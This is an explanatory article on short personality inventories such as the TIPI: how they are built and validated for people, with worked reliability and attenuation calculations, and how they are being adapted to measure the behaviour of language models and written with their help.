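# Short-form personality inventories for language models and their validity

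## What a short personality test measures, and who counts as the respondent

A personality inventory is a list of short statements that respondents rate by how well each one describes them. A psychologist converts the ratings into scores on a few broad traits, such as extraversion. Many inventories for adults contain dozens or hundreds of statements. A short one may have ten, which makes it faster but less precise. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same inventories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a few have since written tests specifically for models.

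A short test for models is appealing mostly because it requires fewer answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) put 344 questions to 25 models and repeated each question 30 times, because a model's answer can vary from one asking to the next. That took 10,320 answers per model and about 258,000 in all. At the same rate, a developer who wanted to know whether a model grew more long-winded during training would need 412,800 answers to compare 40 checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). With ten questions, the developer would need 12,000. These answers are single digits, which a program can read, but somebody has to judge answers that are paragraphs. Contreras also collected 2,500 free-text replies and had human raters score only 300 of them.

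Psychologists have long faced the problem that full personality inventories take too long for some studies of people. In *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*, Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) estimate that the 240-item NEO-PI-R takes about 45 minutes. Their own Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) takes about one minute, and they offered it for studies that might otherwise include no personality measure. In such a pair, the longer test is the full form, and the abbreviated test used in its place is the short form.

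### Two items and a score

A trait is a tendency that differs between respondents and shows across many situations. Someone who talks a lot at one party may just be in a good mood, but someone who also talks a lot in meetings and in queues is extraverted. Respondents have to differ because a test can't rank them if they all behave alike. Contreras's 25 models came close to this on deference, the tendency to stay within the request and withhold judgment. They all scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on a five-point scale, which means they all rejected a deferential description of themselves and differed only in how firmly they did so.

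The *Ten-Item Personality Inventory* (TIPI) covers the Big Five, the most widely used scheme of personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (psychologists call its low end neuroticism) and openness to experience. Each trait has two items. An item is one question, statement or scenario that yields one score. Every TIPI item completes the phrase "I see myself as", and the respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The extraversion items are "Extraverted, enthusiastic", which is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and "Reserved, quiet", which is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less.

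Before averaging the two answers, which are on a 7-point scale, the scorer must subtract the reverse-keyed one from 8. The official scoring page, *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)*, gives the example of a respondent who answers 5 to "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and 2 to "Reserved, quiet". The 2 becomes 6, so the extraversion score is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5.

The reverse-keyed item helps cancel response bias, which is a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. Suppose a respondent answers 6 to everything. With two forward-keyed items, the respondent would score 6 and look very outgoing. With one of each, the second 6 becomes 2 and the score is (6 + 2)/2 = 4, the exact middle of the scale. But a respondent who honestly answers 4 to both items gets the same score, so anyone who suspects a bias should look at the two raw answers as well as their average.

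### Reliability and validity

Every score includes some measurement error, such as when a respondent misreads a word or wavers between 5 and 6. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not due to this error. If the scores in a hypothetical group have a variance of 2.0, and 0.6 of that is error, reliability is 1.4/2.0 = .70.

Nobody can observe the error directly, so testers estimate it. One estimate is internal consistency, usually in the form of Cronbach's alpha, which rests on how strongly the items of a scale correlate with one another once the scorer has turned the reverse-keyed ones round. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the standardised version is

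$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Alpha rises with the number of items, even when their average correlation stays the same. Two items that correlate at .50 give an alpha of .67, while ten items with the same average correlation give .91. A two-item scale therefore tends to have a lower alpha than a longer one. Gosling and colleagues report .68 for TIPI extraversion, which has two items.

Retest reliability is the correlation between scores from two occasions. When 180 of the students in the same study took the TIPI again six weeks later, their two extraversion scores correlated at .77.

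A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that a response bias can make items correlate just as a shared trait would, and testers can't distinguish the two from alpha alone. A test is valid if its scores measure what they are said to measure, and testers check this in several ways.

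Content validity is how well the items cover the trait and apply to the respondent. Gosling's *A Note on Alpha Reliability and Factor Structure in the TIPI* gives an example of poor coverage. A scale made of "Talkative, verbal" and "Untalkative, quiet" would have an excellent alpha because the two items are near-opposites, but it would measure only talkativeness, which is one part of extraversion.

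Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same trait. TIPI extraversion correlates at .87 with the extraversion scale of the 44-item Big Five Inventory, or BFI. That is high for a two-item scale, but the same students rated themselves on both tests, so a student's flattering self-image would affect both scores.

Criterion validity is how well scores predict behaviour measured independently of the test. There is evidence of it for human inventories. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on measuring the behaviour of language models, cites long-running studies in which Big Five scores predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment.

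There is much less evidence for models. Contreras's scale for verbosity (the habit of adding background, caveats and offers that nobody requested) had an alpha of .94. Models' scores on it correlated at .40 with human ratings of how verbose their replies were, and at .12 with the number of words they wrote. With 25 models, the 95% interval around the .40 runs from −.18 to .70, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong, and the high alpha doesn't help determine which.

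### When the respondent is a language model

A respondent is whoever or whatever answers the test. Calling a language model a respondent need not imply that it has a personality the way a person does. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner state behind them. That is enough for the developer with 40 checkpoints, who only wants to know how the model will behave.

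Language models differ from human respondents in large practical ways, some of which help the tester. A person who has just rated "Reserved, quiet" will remember doing so a minute later, so asking again mostly measures memory. A model that starts a new conversation has no trace of the previous one in its context, the text it works from. Each time an item is given in a new conversation is called a run, and a tester can do as many runs as the budget allows.

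Runs differ because a model generates text by sampling from a probability distribution over possible next words. A setting called temperature controls how much the sampling varies. The natural score for an item is therefore its average over runs. In another invented example, a model that answers 5 in fifteen runs, 4 in twelve and 2 in three scores (75 + 48 + 6)/30 = 4.3 on that item. Seven of the 25 models in Contreras's study also gave access to the probabilities, so the expected answer could be computed directly. Scores from the two methods had a mean correlation of .999. Thirty runs are evidently plenty for this kind of item, and a tester with access to the probabilities needs far fewer.

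Running the same model more times does not add respondents. Half of Contreras's data has 375 rows per item, from 25 models run 15 times each. Treating those rows as 375 respondents would make every result look far more certain than it is, so he weighted each row by 1/15 to bring the effective sample back to 25. Even 25 overstates the number of independent respondents, because some of the models come from the same developer and share training data and methods.

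Repetition can also make a test look better than it is. The average scores from runs 1–15 and runs 16–30 correlated at .965 or higher on all five of Contreras's scales, well above the .77 for students over six weeks. But the model, prompt and settings were the same in both halves, and all the self-report runs took place within about a week. The correlations measure how consistently a model answers one exact question, which has little to do with whether it would give the same answer if the wording changed.

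That is a serious gap, because a model's answers depend on the prompt and settings around the item. Ye and colleagues list sensitivity to prompts, context and sampling method among the reasons to question whether a model has stable traits. The order of questions can also affect the answers. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave the TIPI and four longer inventories to five models that are now several generations old. They asked the questions in batches of ten, so the model read each question along with the others in its batch, and they shuffled the questions to spread out any influence this had. Contreras avoided the problem by giving every item its own conversation, which requires more calls.

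The test may also be in a model's training data, which includes large amounts of web text, because the TIPI's items and scoring key are both on public web pages. Researchers call this data contamination, and they worry that the model will reproduce a familiar pattern of answers. Bhandari and colleagues had GPT-4o and similar models reword every question, used a second program to score how close each new version was in meaning to the original, and reworked any that scored below 0.7. This is a sensible precaution, but a similarity score can't show whether a model still recognises the questionnaire, and a reworded item lacks the evidence from human respondents that supported the original.

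Some items may not apply to a chatbot. It isn't obvious what "Anxious, easily upset" would mean for one. The prompt in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lets the model answer "N/A" when a statement has no stable counterpart in an AI system, an option human respondents would rarely need.

### Model, run and persona

The practical unit of comparison is one language model with a stated system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's words) and stated settings. Two checkpoints under the same prompt count as two respondents. One checkpoint under two different system prompts also counts as two, because the prompt can change behaviour as much as further training might. Thirty runs of one checkpoint under one prompt are thirty measurements of a single respondent.

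A persona is a character that the model plays on request. If a tester writes "You are a shy librarian" above the TIPI and the model returns a low extraversion score, the score shows that the model can play a shy librarian. That may be worth knowing, but it is no basis for ranking the model against others. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* uses a prompt intended to rule out role-play, which tells the model to answer as itself, from its "usual stable tendencies". Contreras's instructions assigned no character and dealt mainly with the answer format. Neither approach guarantees a neutral respondent. Contreras concedes that a questionnaire may itself bring out a "survey-taking" persona, whose answers differ from what the model does in ordinary chat.

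It is sometimes unclear what counts as one respondent. Contreras treated DeepSeek R1 as a single respondent, although roughly 80% of its answers came through one hosting service and 20% through another. That is reasonable if both services run the same model in the same way, which an outsider can't easily check. The best a tester can do is record the model version, host, system prompt and temperature, and hold them constant.

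### Describing behaviour and showing it

The TIPI consists of self-report items, which are statements about oneself that the respondent rates for agreement. Contreras wrote 240 such items about model behavior. A forward-keyed item for verbosity is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and a reverse-keyed one is "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question".

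A scenario item measures the same trait by describing a situation and scoring what the respondent chooses or writes. Psychologists call this a situational judgment test. In an invented item for verbosity, a user asks for exactly three bullet points on how to store fresh basil. The model chooses whether to give only the three bullet points (1 point) or to add a sentence (2), a paragraph (3), or several paragraphs (4) of background. Contreras's 60 scenario items have this form, with four options in steps of roughly equal size. The options appear in a new random order each time so that a preference for the first one isn't mistaken for a trait.

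The tester can also use the same scenario without options, by sending the request about basil as an ordinary message and scoring the reply. A model that picks from a list is still predicting its own behaviour, and Contreras counts his four-option scenarios as a second kind of self-report. When the model writes the reply, the tester can see whether it adds the extra paragraphs. *Your LLM, Your Style* goes further and bases its measurement on behaviour in situations, because the traits behind a human questionnaire may not correspond to anything in a model.

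When Contreras compared agreement items with four-option scenarios written for the same tendencies, the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with a mean correlation of −.067. Part of this could be noise, since each tendency had only five scenarios but twenty agreement items. Still, two good measures of one trait should agree far better than that, so at least one format was probably measuring something other than the intended tendency. Contreras did not establish which one, because he compared only the agreement-item scores with free-text replies.

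The developer with 40 checkpoints needs a battery not much longer than the TIPI, where a battery is a set of scenario items that together give a score on one or more traits. The first step is to find out how psychologists make such short forms for people, and how much precision they lose by doing so. It is also an open question whether a behavioural counterpart for models is possible at all, given how much their answers change with wording and format. If it is, somebody still has to choose which ten scenarios to keep from the hundreds one could write.

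## How short inventories for people are built and validated

Psychologists shorten a personality test either by writing a few new items that each cover a broad range of content or by keeping a few items from an existing full form. Gosling and colleagues used the first method for the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI). They also reported the versions that worked less well, so readers can follow how the test was developed.

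Their ambitions for it were modest. They compared very short tests to methadone clinics and condom distribution, which reduce the harm from something people will do anyway. Researchers who have only a minute for a personality test would otherwise make up a few questions. Visitors to a website may leave before the end of a long questionnaire, and participants in a study of group impressions may have to rate several other people on several traits repeatedly. There was also some evidence that a short test could be valid. The psychologist Matthias Burisch had found that self-ratings on a nine-item depression scale correlated with ratings by peers at .54, compared with .51 for the full 50-item scale.

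### Writing the ten items

In a pilot study, Gosling and colleagues tested single items that named a trait, such as "Extraverted" or "Conscientious", and compared the answers with scores on the 44-item BFI. The correlation was .81 for extraversion but only .22 for conscientiousness. Laypeople, the intended respondents, found the word "conscientious" hard to interpret. When judges who knew the Big Five used the same item to rate other people, the correlation was .81.

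The researchers therefore looked for more familiar descriptors. They took most of them from Lewis Goldberg's list of adjectives that mark the Big Five, the adjectives in the BFI, and a related checklist, and made the final choice by consensus. They wanted the descriptors to cover both ends of each trait and to span its facets, the narrower tendencies that make it up (sociability is a facet of extraversion). Where they could, they avoided words that are extremely flattering or insulting. They also avoided plain negations, so the reverse-keyed extraversion item is "Reserved, quiet" rather than "Not extraverted", and they tried not to pick descriptors that repeat one another.

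The Five-Item Personality Inventory (FIPI) came first and has one long item per trait. Its extraversion item was "Extraverted, enthusiastic", with a note in brackets defining this as sociable, assertive, talkative and active, and not reserved or shy. A single item like this can cover a trait quite well, but without a second answer to compare it with, the tester can't tell a real extravert from somebody who agrees with every statement, notice a typing error, or compute alpha.

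For the TIPI, the researchers cut each item to two descriptors to make room for a second item from the opposite end of the trait. The conscientiousness items were "Dependable, self-disciplined" and "Disorganized, careless", whose four descriptors overlap little. The test still took about a minute to complete.

Pairing two descriptors in one item packs a lot into each answer, but it can make the answer ambiguous. The instructions ask respondents to rate the pair together, "even if one characteristic applies more strongly than the other". Someone who is dependable but has no self-discipline has to compromise, and the tester can't distinguish their rating of 4 from that of someone who is average on both.

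### Comparing the TIPI with longer tests

In the main study, 1,813 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin took the TIPI and the BFI in one battery of questionnaires, with others placed between the two so that answers to one would have less influence on the other. Six weeks later, 180 of the students took the TIPI again, along with the 240-item NEO-PI-R. The table gives Gosling and colleagues' results for each trait.

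| Trait | Correlation with the BFI | Correlation with the NEO-PI-R, six weeks later | Retest correlation, six weeks | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .87 | .65 | .77 | .68 |
| Agreeableness | .70 | .59 | .71 | .40 |
| Conscientiousness | .75 | .68 | .76 | .50 |
| Emotional stability | .81 | .66 (sign reversed) | .70 | .73 |
| Openness | .65 | .56 | .62 | .45 |

The TIPI's correlations with the BFI average .77. In an earlier sample of 462 people, the BFI's correlations averaged .81 with a 100-adjective inventory and .73 with the 60-item NEO-FFI. By that standard, the ten-item TIPI does about as well as the NEO-FFI. This comparison probably overstates the TIPI's performance, because some of its descriptors came from the BFI, and students who saw the same words twice in one session would tend to give matching answers.

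The NEO-PI-R was a harder test, since it was not a main source of the descriptors and the students took it six weeks later. The TIPI's correlations with it range from .56 to .68. The BFI's correlations with the NEO-PI-R, in the same students, range from .66 to .76, so a large part of the drop is not due to the TIPI's length. The TIPI came within .02 of the BFI on conscientiousness and emotional stability, but fell short by .11 on extraversion and .12 on openness.

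A scale should also correlate only weakly with measures of other traits, which psychologists call discriminant validity. The TIPI's five scales correlated with one another at .20 on average, ignoring the sign, the same as the BFI's five scales and far below the .77 between matching scales of the two tests. The highest correlation within the TIPI was .36, between openness and extraversion. It seems to come from the item "Open to new experiences, complex", which correlated almost as strongly with BFI extraversion (.34) as with BFI openness (.43). The other openness item, "Conventional, uncreative", separated the two traits much better, correlating at −.26 with extraversion and −.61 with openness.

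The BFI and the TIPI measure slightly different versions of openness. The NEO-PI-R divides the trait into six facets. BFI openness correlated at .58 with the aesthetics facet and .62 with the ideas facet, compared with .40 and .41 for the TIPI. The TIPI had the higher correlation only for actions (.51 against .44) and values (.28 against .21). A researcher who wants to know who enjoys poetry and who enjoys trying new food would get somewhat different answers from the two scales.

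The ten-item test's retest correlations averaged .72. The BFI's averaged .80, but over only two weeks and in a different group of students, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the shorter test and how much from the longer wait. The comparison with the FIPI is clearer, because the FIPI averaged only .68 even over two weeks. Its correlations with the BFI averaged .65 in a sample of 1,704. The second item per trait evidently helped, without making the test take longer.

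### Strangers and outside measures

All of these figures compare one self-rating with another. Gosling and colleagues also had 60 students from the first study talk for 15 minutes in same-sex pairs of strangers and rate each other, then compared these ratings with the students' earlier self-ratings. They did this only with the FIPI and the BFI, so the original paper has no such figure for the TIPI.

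The self-ratings and the strangers' ratings correlated at .26 on average with the FIPI and at .35 with the BFI. For agreeableness, the correlation was .02 with the FIPI and .24 with the BFI, while for conscientiousness it was .31 with the FIPI and .26 with the BFI. With 59 students providing usable data, however, a correlation of .31 has a 95% interval from about .06 to .52, so the differences between the inventories on single traits mean very little. The averages are consistent with a modest loss from shortening, though even the 44-item self-report matched the impressions strangers formed in 15 minutes only weakly.

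The remaining test was whether the TIPI correlates with other measures in the same way as the BFI. The students also completed 14 such measures, including scales for talkativeness and depression, four scales for musical taste, and single questions about political views, wealth and athletic ability. BFI extraversion correlated at .58 with talkativeness, −.23 with depression and .14 with wealth. The TIPI's correlations were weaker but followed the same pattern, at .53, −.16 and .10.

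To measure the match, the researchers listed a BFI scale's correlations with all 14 measures in one column and the TIPI scale's in another. They then applied Fisher's transformation, which makes correlations of different sizes easier to compare, and correlated the two columns. The result was between .91 and .99 for all five traits. These figures overstate the match because, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, a list that mixes strongly and weakly related measures can produce a high column correlation by itself. The figure for openness was .91, even though its correlation with a liking for reflective and complex music was .42 with the BFI and only .28 with the TIPI.

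The outside measures were also self-report questionnaires, including the questions on how attractive and intelligent the students were. The TIPI can therefore replace the BFI in research that relates personality to other self-reports. Criterion validity would require a measure of the students' behavior, which the study lacks.

The large sample provided norms, meaning the average and spread of scores in a known group. Norms help interpret scores such as the 5.5 on extraversion from the scoring example. The students averaged 4.44 on extraversion with a standard deviation of 1.45, so 5.5 is (5.5 − 4.44)/1.45 = 0.73 standard deviations above the mean. On agreeableness they averaged 5.23 with a standard deviation of 1.11, so the same score would be only 0.24 standard deviations above the mean. Raw scores on different traits therefore can't be compared, and these norms are little help in interpreting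 the scores of a respondent who is unlike a Texan undergraduate.

### Later checks and translations

The official page, *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)*, lists translations into about 25 languages, including six Spanish versions. Gosling notes there that some were validated more thoroughly than others and that he can't vouch for them. Some, such as the Japanese, Georgian and European Portuguese versions, come with a validation paper. For the German version, Gosling and two colleagues compared self-ratings with peer ratings, a kind of check the original paper made only for the FIPI.

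A test that works on psychology students may do worse on people who vary more in age and education. When researchers gave a German version of the TIPI to a representative sample of the general population, they could not confirm its good properties. They replaced it with a set of 16 adjectives, which was more reliable and fitted the Big Five structure.

The TIPI compares well with other inventories of similar length. Gosling's page reports an unpublished comparison with a five-item and another ten-item inventory, in which scores on all three agreed about equally well with NEO-PI-R scores from several weeks later. It also cites a comparison published in 2008, which found slightly better validity for the TIPI. Because Gosling developed the test, the published result deserves more weight.

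Ehrhart, Ehrhart and colleagues (2009), in *Testing the latent factor structure and construct validity*, examined whether the ten items reflect five underlying traits. They used latent-variable methods, which estimate the trait separately from the error in each item, and compared the ten items with a 50-item inventory.

A two-item scale makes this kind of analysis difficult, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose a single trait is the only reason that two items correlate. The correlation between them then equals the product of their loadings, where a loading is the correlation between an item and the trait:

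$$r_{12} = \lambda_1 \lambda_2$$

The two extraversion items correlate at .59 once the scorer has reversed one of them. That could be .77 × .77, or it could be .90 × .66, and nothing in the two items can settle which. With a third item there are three correlations for three loadings, and the equations have a solution:

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

If three items correlate at .48, .40 and .30 (invented numbers), the first loading is √(.48 × .40/.30) = .80, and the other two are .60 and .50. Two items give only one correlation, which isn't enough to determine two loadings. A researcher with only two items per trait can still estimate them by modelling all five traits at once, because correlations with the other traits' items supply the missing information, but the estimates then depend on the rest of the model being right.

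### Selecting items from a full form

The second route starts from a test that already works. An early example is Gerard Saucier's 40-item inventory from 1994. According to Gosling and colleagues, he chose the adjectives from Goldberg's set of 100 that were most purely related to a single trait and would form a reliable scale. With this approach, the test builder has items that respondents have already answered and statistics for each. But items chosen because they correlate strongly with one another may all measure the same narrow part of the trait.

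Of the inventories made this way, the BFI-10 is the most similar to the TIPI, and it also has two items per trait. Rammstedt and John (2007), in *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, cut it from the 44-item BFI in English and German. Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2013), in *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*, later tested it on a large sample representative of the population, the kind that had caused problems for the German TIPI, and judged its reliability and validity sufficient.

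The Mini-IPIP has 20 items, four per trait, taken from a 50-item test made of statements in the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) reports alphas at or well above .60 in all five of its studies. Scores were about as stable as those on the 50-item test, both over a few weeks and over several months.

Most of the difference between an alpha of .60 and the TIPI's .40 for agreeableness or .45 for openness comes from the number of items. Four items that correlate at .27 on average have an alpha of .60, while two items with the same correlation have an alpha of only .43.

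Christopher Soto and Oliver John took more care over facets when they shortened the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI that divides each trait into three facets. Conscientiousness, for instance, consists of organization, productiveness and responsibility. The 30-item short form (BFI-2-S) has two items per facet, as UC San Diego's scoring key shows, so a tester can still score the facets separately. The 15-item extra-short form (BFI-2-XS) has one item per facet. Its conscientiousness items are "Tends to be disorganized", "Has difficulty getting started on tasks" and "Is reliable, can always be counted on". Their coverage is close to that of the TIPI's two conscientiousness items, but each item contains one idea instead of two. Three items are also enough for the loading calculation above.

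An odd number of items can't be split evenly between regular and reverse-keyed ones, so a habit of agreeing shifts the score. According to UC San Diego's key for the extra-short form, two of the three conscientiousness items are reverse-keyed, but only one of the three negative emotionality items is. If a respondent answers 4 to everything on the five-point scale, each reverse-keyed answer is scored as a 2. The respondent gets (2 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.67 on conscientiousness and (4 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3.33 on negative emotionality. Since the middle of the scale is 3, this person looks slightly careless and slightly anxious. The TIPI has one item of each kind per trait, so the effect would cancel out.

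| Short form | Items per trait | How the developers chose the items | Evidence on reliability | Facet coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPI | 2 | New pairs of descriptors, chosen for breadth | Alpha .40 to .73; retest .62 to .77 over six weeks | Several facets within each item; no facet scores |
| BFI-10 | 2 | Cut from the 44-item BFI, in English and German | Sufficient in a representative sample | At most one facet per item; no facet scores |
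| Mini-IPIP | 4 | Cut from a 50-item IPIP test | Alpha at or above .60 in five studies; retest close to the full form's | Similar to other broad Big Five measures |
| BFI-2-S | 6 | Two items for each of three facets | High retest stability in the German version | Three facets, each with its own score |
| BFI-2-XS | 3 | One item for each of three facets | High retest stability in the German version | Three facets; no facet scores |

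Large surveys have since adopted the extra-short form. The 2023 round of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, used it in 29 countries. In *Going Global*, Rammstedt, Roemer and colleagues describe translating the 15 items into 24 languages and adapting them into 39 versions. Having fewer items to translate is another practical reason for keeping a test short.

### Language models as item writers

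Writing and choosing items takes experts a lot of time, and a few researchers have tried giving the work to a language model, though the resulting tests are still for people. Barends and de Vries (2024), in *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had ChatGPT 4.0 write a 24-item test of the HEXACO, a six-trait scheme that adds honesty-humility to a modified Big Five. De Vries had earlier written a 24-item HEXACO test himself, which gave them a good standard of comparison.

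The researchers gave ChatGPT the definitions of the six traits and their facets and asked for four items per trait. The items had to describe things that other people could observe, sound neither flattering nor unflattering, and draw varied answers. At least one in four had to be reverse-keyed. Items also had to avoid slang and repetition and contain only one idea each, which would have ruled out every item on the TIPI. The researchers checked the results by hand and sent two English items and eight Dutch translations back for rewriting.

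They then gave the tests to 682 people, whose average age of 35 suggests that most were not students. Everyone took de Vries's short test, a 60-item HEXACO inventory, and one of three ChatGPT versions, assigned at random. Among the 228 people who took the first version, the average alpha was .51 for ChatGPT's items and .53 for de Vries's. Correlations with the 60-item inventory averaged .68 for ChatGPT's items and .72 for de Vries's. ChatGPT's items did significantly worse only on honesty-humility, at .50 against .65.

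The results were similar for two attitudes that the HEXACO usually predicts. One is support for hierarchy between social groups, which tends to be stronger in people who score low on honesty-humility. The correlation was −.24 with ChatGPT's scale and −.35 with de Vries's. Barends and de Vries found no significant difference between the two, but a difference of this size could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 228, so it's safer to call the machine-written test roughly as good as de Vries's than equal to it.

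For the other two versions, the researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite its items, once for higher internal consistency and once for better content validity. Neither rewrite worked. The rewrite for consistency had an average alpha of .56, not significantly above the original's .51. The rewrite for content validity made the emotionality scale worse, lowering its alpha from .53 to .22 and its correlation with the 60-item inventory from .78 to .50. In the rewrite for consistency, ChatGPT could have raised alpha by covering fewer facets of each trait, which the instructions allowed, but it kept one item for each facet. The researchers suspect that their item-writing rules left it little room for other changes.

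ChatGPT also mislabelled one honesty-humility item as reverse-keyed, and the hand-check missed the error, which remained in all three versions. The scale therefore had no reverse-keyed items and no protection against response bias. The same thing happened to the agreeableness scale in the version meant to improve content validity.

*Personality by Prompt* (2026) compared the TIPI with two ten-item Big Five tests written by GPT-4 Turbo, one from a minimal prompt and one from a prompt that defined the traits. A sample of 111 Italian university students took both tests and the Italian TIPI. Including the definitions did not clearly help. The test from the minimal prompt agreed with the TIPI at least as well as the other test on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and the test from the prompt with definitions did better only on openness. Across both tests, correlations with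 the TIPI ranged from .25 to .74.

The minimal-prompt test was more reliable than the TIPI, with values of McDonald's omega (a close relative of alpha) between .62 and .90. The paper presents this as a strength, which is doubtful. For a scale of two equally good items to reach .90, the items must correlate at about .82, whereas an alpha of .45, the original TIPI's figure for openness, requires a correlation of only .29. Items that correlate at .82 may be nearly the same question, a redundancy the TIPI's developers tried to avoid. The test's correlation of .25 with the TIPI on one trait is consistent with this, although the TIPI's low reliability would also lower that correlation.

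Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and current ones may follow keying instructions better. Even better-written items would still need to be tested on people, though. Barends and de Vries needed answers from 212 people to discover that the emotionality scale had got worse.

### A procedure for building a short form

A test builder who followed the better practices in this work would proceed roughly as follows.

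1. Decide what the scores are for and how much time respondents have. If there is time for an established full form, use that.
2. Define each trait and list its facets, so that there is something to check coverage against.
3. Look for a full form with published item statistics. If a good one exists, select from it, and if not, write new items.
4. Take at least two items per trait, one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed. Take three or more to estimate loadings for each trait separately, and four or six if the keys should also balance.
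5. Spread the items over different facets. Reject any item that merely repeats or negates another, however much it would raise alpha.
6. Try the wording on people like the intended respondents. An item that only experts understand will fail, as "Conscientious" did.
7. Check the scoring key by hand, item by item, especially if a language model wrote the items.
8. Give the short form and a longer measure to a large sample, with other tasks in between. Report the correlation for each trait and the correlations between different traits, and look at single items when one of the latter is high.
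9. Repeat the short form after several weeks with some of the same people. If the longer measure is the standard of comparison, repeat it after the same interval.
10. Compare both tests with outside measures, including at least one that doesn't come from the respondent, such as ratings by acquaintances or a record of behaviour.
11. Publish the items, the key and the norms, and test the short form again on a different population and in every new translation.

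## What is lost when a test is shortened

Removing items from a test makes its scores less reliable, and a test builder can estimate the loss before anyone takes the shorter version. The usual tool is the Spearman-Brown formula. If a scale has reliability ρ and its length changes by a factor of *n*, the new reliability is

$$\rho_{new} = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If an eight-item scale has a reliability of .80, setting *n* to 1/8 gives the reliability of a single item, .10/.30 = .33, which is also the average correlation between items. Setting *n* to 1/4 gives the reliability of a two-item version, .20/.40 = .50. Error therefore makes up half the variance in the short version's scores, compared with a fifth for the full scale.

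A shortened test measures a trait less reliably because each answer reflects error and the peculiarities of its item as well as the trait. Averaging many answers preserves the trait's contribution while the other influences partly cancel out, but little cancels out when there are only two answers.

Removing items from a long test lowers its reliability only slightly at first. Widaman, Little and colleagues (2011), in *On Creating and Using Short Forms of Scales in Secondary Research*, calculated reliability for scales whose items correlate at .30 on average. Reliability is .94 with 40 items, .90 with 20, .81 with 10 and .68 with 5. Going from 40 items to 20 lowers it by .04, while going from 10 to 5 lowers it by .13. Most full forms in psychology have only 10 to 20 items per trait, so shortening them usually reduces reliability more than the first cuts to a 40-item test would.

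The formula assumes that the discarded items are as good as the ones kept. The actual loss will be smaller than predicted if the test builder keeps the best items, and larger if the builder chooses badly.

### Weaker correlations and larger samples

Measurement error also weakens the correlation between a test and anything else, which psychologists call attenuation. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities:

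$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Suppose a trait correlates at .30 with a perfectly measured outcome, such as days absent from work. The eight-item scale will show a correlation of about .30 × √.80 = .27, and the two-item version about .30 × √.50 = .21. Because weaker correlations are harder to detect, the researcher needs about 107 people with the eight-item scale and 172 with the two-item version to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result at the usual 5% level. The table extends the example to other lengths, with items that still correlate at .33.

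| Items | Reliability | Observed correlation (true value .30) | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .50 | .21 | 172 |
| 4 | .67 | .24 | 129 |
| 8 | .80 | .27 | 107 |
| 18 | .90 | .28 | 95 |
| 38 | .95 | .29 | 90 |

The short scale can still be the better choice. Testing 107 people on eight items takes 856 answers, while testing 172 people on two items takes 344. If people are easy to recruit but have limited patience, as on a website, it makes sense to ask more people fewer questions. This is much less useful with language models, because there may not be another 65 distinct models to test.

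Researchers can also correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which in the example gives .21/√.50 = .30. Widaman and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw and corrected figures, or using a latent-variable model, which makes a similar correction automatically. In theory, the choice between the short and long forms then shouldn't matter, provided the short one covers the same content.

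The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate it uses. TIPI agreeableness has an alpha of .40 and a six-week retest correlation of .71. If it correlated at .20 with some outcome (an invented figure), the corrected value would be .32 using alpha and .24 using the retest correlation. Correcting also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a small sample, because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it increases the correlation.

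### Breadth against alpha

If a builder tries to make a very short scale reliable by keeping whichever items give the highest alpha, the result tends to be a set of near-synonyms.

Suppose that a broad trait accounts for 30% of the variance in each item, one of the trait's facets for 40%, and error for 30%. Two items from the same facet correlate at .70 because they share both the trait and the facet, while two items from different facets share only the trait and correlate at .30.

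| Pair of items | Alpha | Expected retest correlation | Correlation with the broad trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facet | .82 | .82 | .59 |
| Different facets | .46 | .77 | .68 |

The pair with the much lower alpha is the better measure of the trait. Widaman and colleagues trace the general point to the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who in 1954 described an "attenuation paradox" in which making items more alike raises validity up to a point and then lowers it.

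Gosling makes the same defence of the TIPI in *A Note on Alpha Reliability and Factor Structure in the TIPI*, written after researchers contacted him about low alphas and poorly fitting factor models. He argues that measuring a very broad trait with two items from its opposite ends almost guarantees such results, and that anyone who needs a reliability estimate should use retest correlations. A common guideline supports him. According to Widaman and colleagues, items measuring a broad trait such as extraversion should correlate at about .15 to .35, which implies an alpha between .26 and .52 for a two-item scale. The TIPI's three lowest alphas all fall in this range.

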